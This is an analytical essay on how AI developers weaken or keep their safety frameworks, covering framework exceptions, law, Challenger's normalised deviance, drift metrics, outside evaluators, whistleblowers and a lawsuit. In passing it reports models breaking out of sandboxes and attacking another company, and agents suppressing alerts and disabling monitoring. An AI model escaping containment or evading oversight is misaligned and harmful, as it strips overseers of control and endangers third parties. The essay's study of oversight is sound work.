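OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

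An exception with published conditions is easier to check than a general freedom to reconsider, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met those conditions. The comparison with the rival is also a weak limit. If OpenAI's filters blocked 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 40%, OpenAI could lower its rate to 45% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk therefore has to be the main limit on how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards.

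That condition is easiest to satisfy for misuse, because OpenAI could argue that people it turns away would get the same help from the rival. The argument doesn't apply to accidents. If an OpenAI model escapes its sandbox and attacks another company, the damage is just as great even if a competitor's model might have done the same.

A company can also weaken a framework by narrowing what it covers, a change that readers will miss if they compare only the thresholds that remain. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its framework tracks and left it to other policies, such as its rules for users.

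Much like Anthropic, OpenAI had left the safeguards for its top level, Critical, unspecified. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified them. The August pause over Astra's hacking abilities gave the company a strong reason to set high standards quickly. But it was setting them while its flagship model was on hold, and writing rules early is supposed to avoid that pressure.

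Since announcing a rewrite of the framework that month, OpenAI has introduced major requirements, such as the safety cases for research jobs, through other documents. Anthropic's latest measures, such as the 14-day wait, are also outside its framework, and Amodei described them as voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". Until the companies write such measures into their frameworks, they can drop them without amending anything.

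### The July 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the July 2026 edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds, a change the panel called "moving the goalposts".

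The seven reviewers relied largely on public documents, and they included prominent researchers already worried about advanced AI. Their grades depend partly on how dangerous they think the technology is. The finding about pauses depends less on that judgment, because anyone can compare the old and new texts, and Anthropic itself calls its change a departure from its previous policy. But "weakened" covers different kinds of change, from OpenAI's exception to Anthropic's removal of a general duty.

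The index also shows little about what companies will do. In the months after it appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed important work despite their weaker promises. But OpenAI mostly did so after its models had broken out of their test environments, and a written commitment is mainly meant to make a company stop before something like that happens.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

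California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice both let a developer change its framework, even to weaken it. They mainly require the developer to review the framework regularly and explain any changes. The table compares these rules with Anthropic's procedure.

| | SB 53 | EU code of practice | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, and sooner if the framework may be inadequate or staff may not be following it | Regular internal reviews, and an outside check of compliance about once a year |
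| Disclosing a change | Publish a material change within 30 days | Give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days | Publish by the day it takes effect |
| Reasons | A published justification | A changelog explaining how and why | A record of the differences |
| Outside consent | None | None | The board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto |

SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so breaking a rule is riskier than changing it first. A developer that expects to miss one of its standards can lawfully lower it, release the model and publish a justification up to 30 days later. The law may also encourage companies to write vague rules, since these are harder to break.

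The EU code is stricter in one respect, because it asks developers that sign it to define at least one level of risk that their model has not reached, as METR notes. This is close to the promise Anthropic dropped in March 2025, although the code doesn't require the full set of warning tests that Anthropic had promised.

The duties in SB 53 may not apply to companies' best-known safety policies. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI has a separate governance framework. A company could probably weaken its better-known policy without having to justify the change under SB 53, as long as it left the separate framework unchanged.

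### Making revision possible but costly

A developer could do more than the law requires by letting tighter rules take effect at once but giving 60 days' public notice of looser ones. The developer with the 95% filters would have to wait until December to release its model. Changing the rule would save it about one month instead of three, so finishing the filters would look more attractive. If staff disagreed about whether a change loosened a rule, the company would treat it as a loosening.

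A company's published reasons for changing a safety rule are more useful if they include what the old rule would have required of the models it is developing now. In its March 2025 changelog, Anthropic explained why it had dropped its promise, but not which model the change would affect first. A statement like "under the previous version, we could not release this model in May" would be much more informative than a general argument about complexity.

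Outside consent is the strongest of these protections, and Anthropic already requires a form of it for some decisions. If the company wants to go ahead largely because its own models add little to the danger from other developers' models, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. But the board only has to consult the trust before amending the policy, so it could remove this approval power without the trust's agreement. Requiring the trust's consent for any change that loosens the policy would prevent that.

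It would be more practical to judge each model by the version of the safety rules in force when its final tests began than to ban changes while any model is under review. A large developer nearly always has some model under review, so under a ban it could almost never change its rules. Under the first approach, if Claude Opus 4's final tests began before 14 May 2025, Anthropic would have had to meet the earlier security standard or explain publicly why it hadn't.

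Expiry dates can force a company to reconsider old rules, but if a protection lapses automatically, executives can get rid of it by doing nothing. It is safer to put expiry dates on exceptions. If a rule is causing harm and 60 days is too long to wait, an outside body could approve a 30-day exception for one model. After that, the original rule would apply again unless the company had made a public case for changing it.

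## Checking that the procedures still work

Staff can gradually stop following a company's safety rules while the written rules stay the same. They can also keep following every rule long after the rules have stopped reducing any danger. People who read only the published framework would notice neither problem.

### How NASA came to accept a damaged seal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets after two rubber O-rings failed to seal it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used NASA's records and interviews to work out why engineers had kept flying with a joint they knew had problems.

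Gas first damaged an O-ring in November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight. The design did not allow for any damage. Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, investigated and ran tests. They concluded that a ring could lose more material than this one had and still seal the joint, and that the second ring was a backup. They accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again.

Vaughan found the same sequence repeated over the next four years. Engineers saw a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched. Each acceptance became the starting point for the next review. Damage appeared on several flights in 1984. In January 1985, after unusually cold weather, gas got past the first ring. That April, gas burned through a first ring and damaged the second, its backup. NASA then imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar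 to flying, but waived it before every later flight, including Challenger's last.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which repeated departures from a standard come to seem acceptable because nothing has yet gone wrong. NASA's procedures allowed waivers and staff filled in the required paperwork, so in her account people caused the disaster largely by following the rules.

The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying with the rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged this advice. The evidence for it was weak, partly because gas had also got past a ring on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers withdrew the objection, and the NASA officials who gave final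 approval never heard about it.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident found ring damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four colder flights. The engineers had mostly compared damaged flights with one another and left out the available data on undamaged flights, which made the effect of temperature hard to see.

### Objections to Vaughan's account

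In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had used culture to explain what was largely a matter of power. Thiokol's engineers opposed a cold launch, which they had not come to see as normal, and their managers overruled them. One of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, testified that NASA usually expected contractors to show that a launch was safe, but that night expected them to prove it was unsafe.

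Both accounts seem partly right. Vaughan explains well why the shuttle was still flying with that joint in 1986, but Perrow better explains what happened the evening before the launch. The accounts also suggest different remedies. An AI developer can counter gradual acceptance by having newcomers re-examine old exceptions, but this would not help engineers whose managers can overrule them.

Vaughan's concept is also easier to apply after an accident than before one. Engineers on any complicated project accept many small anomalies, most of which never hurt anyone, and researchers rarely study the harmless ones. The pattern was not unique to Challenger, though. NASA had also seen foam break off the shuttle's fuel tank on many flights before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

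A developer can distinguish learning from drift if, whenever it accepts an anomaly, it writes down how much worse the anomaly may get before work stops. NASA kept moving its limit as the damage grew. A written limit might also have helped OpenAI's on-call staff, who let a hacking test continue after finding the agents' message board, weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

### Paperwork that doesn't reduce danger

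*Safety Clutter* (2018), by Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues, defines clutter as procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make the actual work safer. Clutter builds up when staff record the same risk in several places, when a company applies a rule made for one kind of work to every kind, and when a procedure goes into more detail than the work needs. A manager can easily add a form after an incident, but removing it is harder because whoever does so may be blamed for the next accident.

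In *Safety Work Versus the Safety of Work* (2019), Rae and Provan distinguished the activities a company does for safety from the prevention of harm. Some activities change the physical conditions of work, such as fitting a guard to a machine. Others demonstrate safety to customers, regulators or courts. A company can keep doing the second kind for years without learning whether they prevent accidents, because they satisfy these outsiders.

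Repairing a sandbox directly improves safety at an AI developer, while writing a report about the sandbox mostly demonstrates that safety to others. Regulators and the public still need some basis for trusting the company, and writing the report may expose a fault. But if engineers spend two weeks describing a sandbox and two hours trying to break out of it, the company probably has the balance wrong.

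Clutter is as hard to identify as an empty veto, because a step that has caught nothing in three years may still guard against something rare. A company can test such a step by planting known faults, a method that also works for testing triage. If reviewers miss the fault five times out of five, the company should redesign the step or drop it. Enabling procedures let staff understand the purpose of what they are doing, so staff can often identify the useless parts right away.

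The usual fix for one kind of decay tends to cause the other. After an accident, managers add checks, which take time, so busy teams ask for exceptions. When managers cut the paperwork, they may remove the record of how many exceptions they were granting.

### Signs to measure

The table lists six signs that an insider or auditor can track. Each also has an innocent explanation, and people can manipulate any of them once managers set a target for it.

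| Sign | What it may mean | Innocent explanation | What a target encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exceptions granted | Staff no longer treat the rule as binding | The work has changed and the rule has not | Relabelling work so that it needs no exception |
| Few reviews that change a decision | Reviewers approve whatever they receive | Teams fix problems before review | Demanding trivial changes |
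| Longer time from concern to answer | Managers are avoiding bad news | Staff are raising harder questions | Quick replies that settle nothing |
| More findings closed after launch | Launch dates take priority over repairs | The late findings are minor | Closing findings without a fix |
| Fewer near misses reported | Staff have stopped reporting | Fewer near misses are happening | Hiding them, or reporting trivia if managers want more |
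| A veto that nobody uses | Reviewers lack power or courage | Few releases have deserved one | Blocking an unimportant product for show |

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control. A company can reduce this problem in its own figures by not basing bonuses or promotions on them, and by having someone outside the team read a sample of the cases behind each one.

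The total number of exceptions can also hide repeated ones. If a company grants 30 exceptions in a year for 30 different reasons, its rules may be too rigid, but if 24 of them waive the same test for the same team, the test has stopped working as a rule. NASA's waivers would have shown up as the same exception before each flight. Similarly, the median response time can hide a long delay. If managers answer nine concerns in two days each and leave the tenth open for three months, the median is still two days, so an auditor should also ask for the oldest unanswered concern.

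Near misses are the hardest to interpret, because a fall in reports can mean either that fewer occurred or that staff reported a smaller share of them. A second source helps to tell which. Suppose staff report 40 near misses in one quarter, and monitoring software separately finds 30, of which staff had reported 12, or 40%. If staff reported the same share of all near misses, about 100 occurred (40 divided by 0.4). In the next quarter, staff report only 20. The software again finds 30, of which staff had reported 6, or 20%. The estimate is still 100, so the company has become no safer and its staff are reporting half as much. This method assumes that people and software notice near misses independently. If both tend to catch the obvious cases, the true total is higher than the estimate.

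### What outside evaluators have found at Anthropic

Outside review helps because a company's leaders can choose which of these figures to believe. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought showed little about overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

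METR then spent 12 August to 29 October examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that progress had roughly doubled, and it reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In informal Slack polls, staff had estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

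Outsiders could not have worked out from public information that the pace had increased. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that results from public models alone still allowed the argument that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump, but results from unreleased models ruled this out. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's report, and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he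 argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The concern about other developers has some merit, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the cuts.

McCandlish stressed that this project was separate from Anthropic's embedded evaluators, whose terms are better. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks, incidents or company practices. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what was removed. METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

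Anthropic compares this with bank supervision, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). The main difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators, while a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. METR takes no payment for assessing risks, but depends on the companies for access to models and the computing credits to run them. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings could lose access at the next renewal.

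### Who controls publication

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The table compares the published terms of those agreements with Anthropic's. The details of access and tasks at OpenAI come from ITPro.

| Evaluator | Access | Task | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | Data on training, computing power and unreleased models; staff interviews | How much AI speeds up research | Anthropic could remove non-public information |
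| METR at Anthropic, embedded | Similar to risk staff, but no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Risks, incidents and practices | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | More limited | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic's approval required |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, some unreleased; training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI can ask for confidential details to come out, but not unfavourable findings |
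| METR at OpenAI | Internal resources as the task requires | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Not reported |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal resources as the task requires | Gaps in alignment tests after training | Not reported |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training runs, working at OpenAI | Debugging and alignment | Will publish findings; terms not reported |

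Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to technical help than to an audit. The other three assignments at OpenAI could show that a monitor fails, but they might not show that managers knew about the failure and granted an exception. METR's embedded team at Anthropic is better placed to find such exceptions because its remit includes the company's practices. It could ask for the log of exceptions and compare it with what staff say.

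Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR proposed that developers let reviewers interview staff privately and publish promptly, and that developers disclose any limits on access. Timing matters because a company could keep a promise not to veto a report but still take four months to agree the redactions, by which time it might have released the model.

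### Ratings of risk culture

Some people try to assess a company's culture from outside. Stelling and colleagues included risk culture in their ratings of twelve safety frameworks, and eight companies scored 10% or lower on it. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for describing safety drills, interviews with engineers and attention to risk in daily work. Anthropic scored 50%, largely for compulsory training in information security.

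The ratings also cover whether staff can raise safety concerns. Anthropic scored 90% because it promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and no contracts that discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy but did not promise protection from retaliation.

Like the study's other scores, these reflect only published promises. xAI got 50% for risk culture, partly for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Earlier the same year, one of its employees had bypassed the review of Grok's prompts. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share test results. A company can raise its score just by writing better policies, so the ratings are vulnerable to Goodhart's law.

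The ratings are still useful for finding promises that companies haven't made. All twelve companies scored zero on letting outside evaluators report without interference. Anthropic's agreement with METR now provides much of this independence, but the ratings don't reflect it because they covered the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy.

### Staff who raise concerns

Employees often notice that safety procedures are weakening before any evaluator does. In 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling very advanced AI, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also complained that his team was short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. An auditor could have checked that complaint against the company's records. Like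 David Robinson in October 2026, Leike made his criticism public only when he left, and by then he could do little to change the company from inside.

Whistleblower laws are meant to let people speak up earlier. California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. These staff can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to directors. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

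SB 53's protections for employees who raise concerns have two important gaps. A product engineer who notices a danger may not count as responsible for managing it. The law's list of recipients also omits private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who takes a concern to one would have to rely on another law or on the evaluator's contract with the company for protection.

Anonymous comments to journalists avoid some of these problems but are hard to evaluate. On 24 November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to a summary on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*, some researchers wanted to limit access to the most advanced unreleased models, while others wanted to stop training them. Staff also questioned whether managers would put safety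 ahead of business growth. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Two dozen people are enough to show that more than one person has the worry, but the two companies employ thousands, and people with concerns are more likely to talk to a reporter. An evaluator could find out how common the worry is by asking all technical staff the same few questions every quarter and publishing the results. One question might be whether they had seen a safety concern go unanswered. The answers would be better evidence than opinions on whether the company has a good safety culture, because they would be about something the respondent saw.

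### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. He wrote that the company told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He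 denied sharing any intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI responded on 9 October that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the breach of trust was significant and went beyond what their letter covered, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not specify what the information was or what the researchers did with it.

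Both sides could be partly right, since someone can raise a real concern and mishandle confidential material while doing so. Outsiders could not check this from what either side said that week. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the case to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November.

Whoever was right, colleagues who can't tell which conversation with an evaluator broke the rules may stop talking to evaluators. OpenAI could reduce that fear by giving staff a written list of what they may share with each evaluator. It could also let the board's safety committee, which received the researchers' letter, review the evidence and publish a conclusion without the confidential details. A sharp fall in the number of staff who contact evaluators after October would suggest that they are afraid to.

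### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky.

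No court has yet upheld these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had worked extensively and transparently to address it, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards (Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

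The number of incidents by itself is weak evidence about culture. The state counts 80, but a company that searches its logs carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't look. Records of what managers knew, which exceptions they granted and how they answered staff would be much stronger evidence, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand them over.

The suit could also discourage openness, because it relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents used inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. In September OpenAI promised to lean towards disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". If courts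 treat each disclosure only as an admission, the company's lawyers will have good reason to advise against keeping that promise. Regulators could counter this by seeking smaller penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly and larger ones for those it hides.
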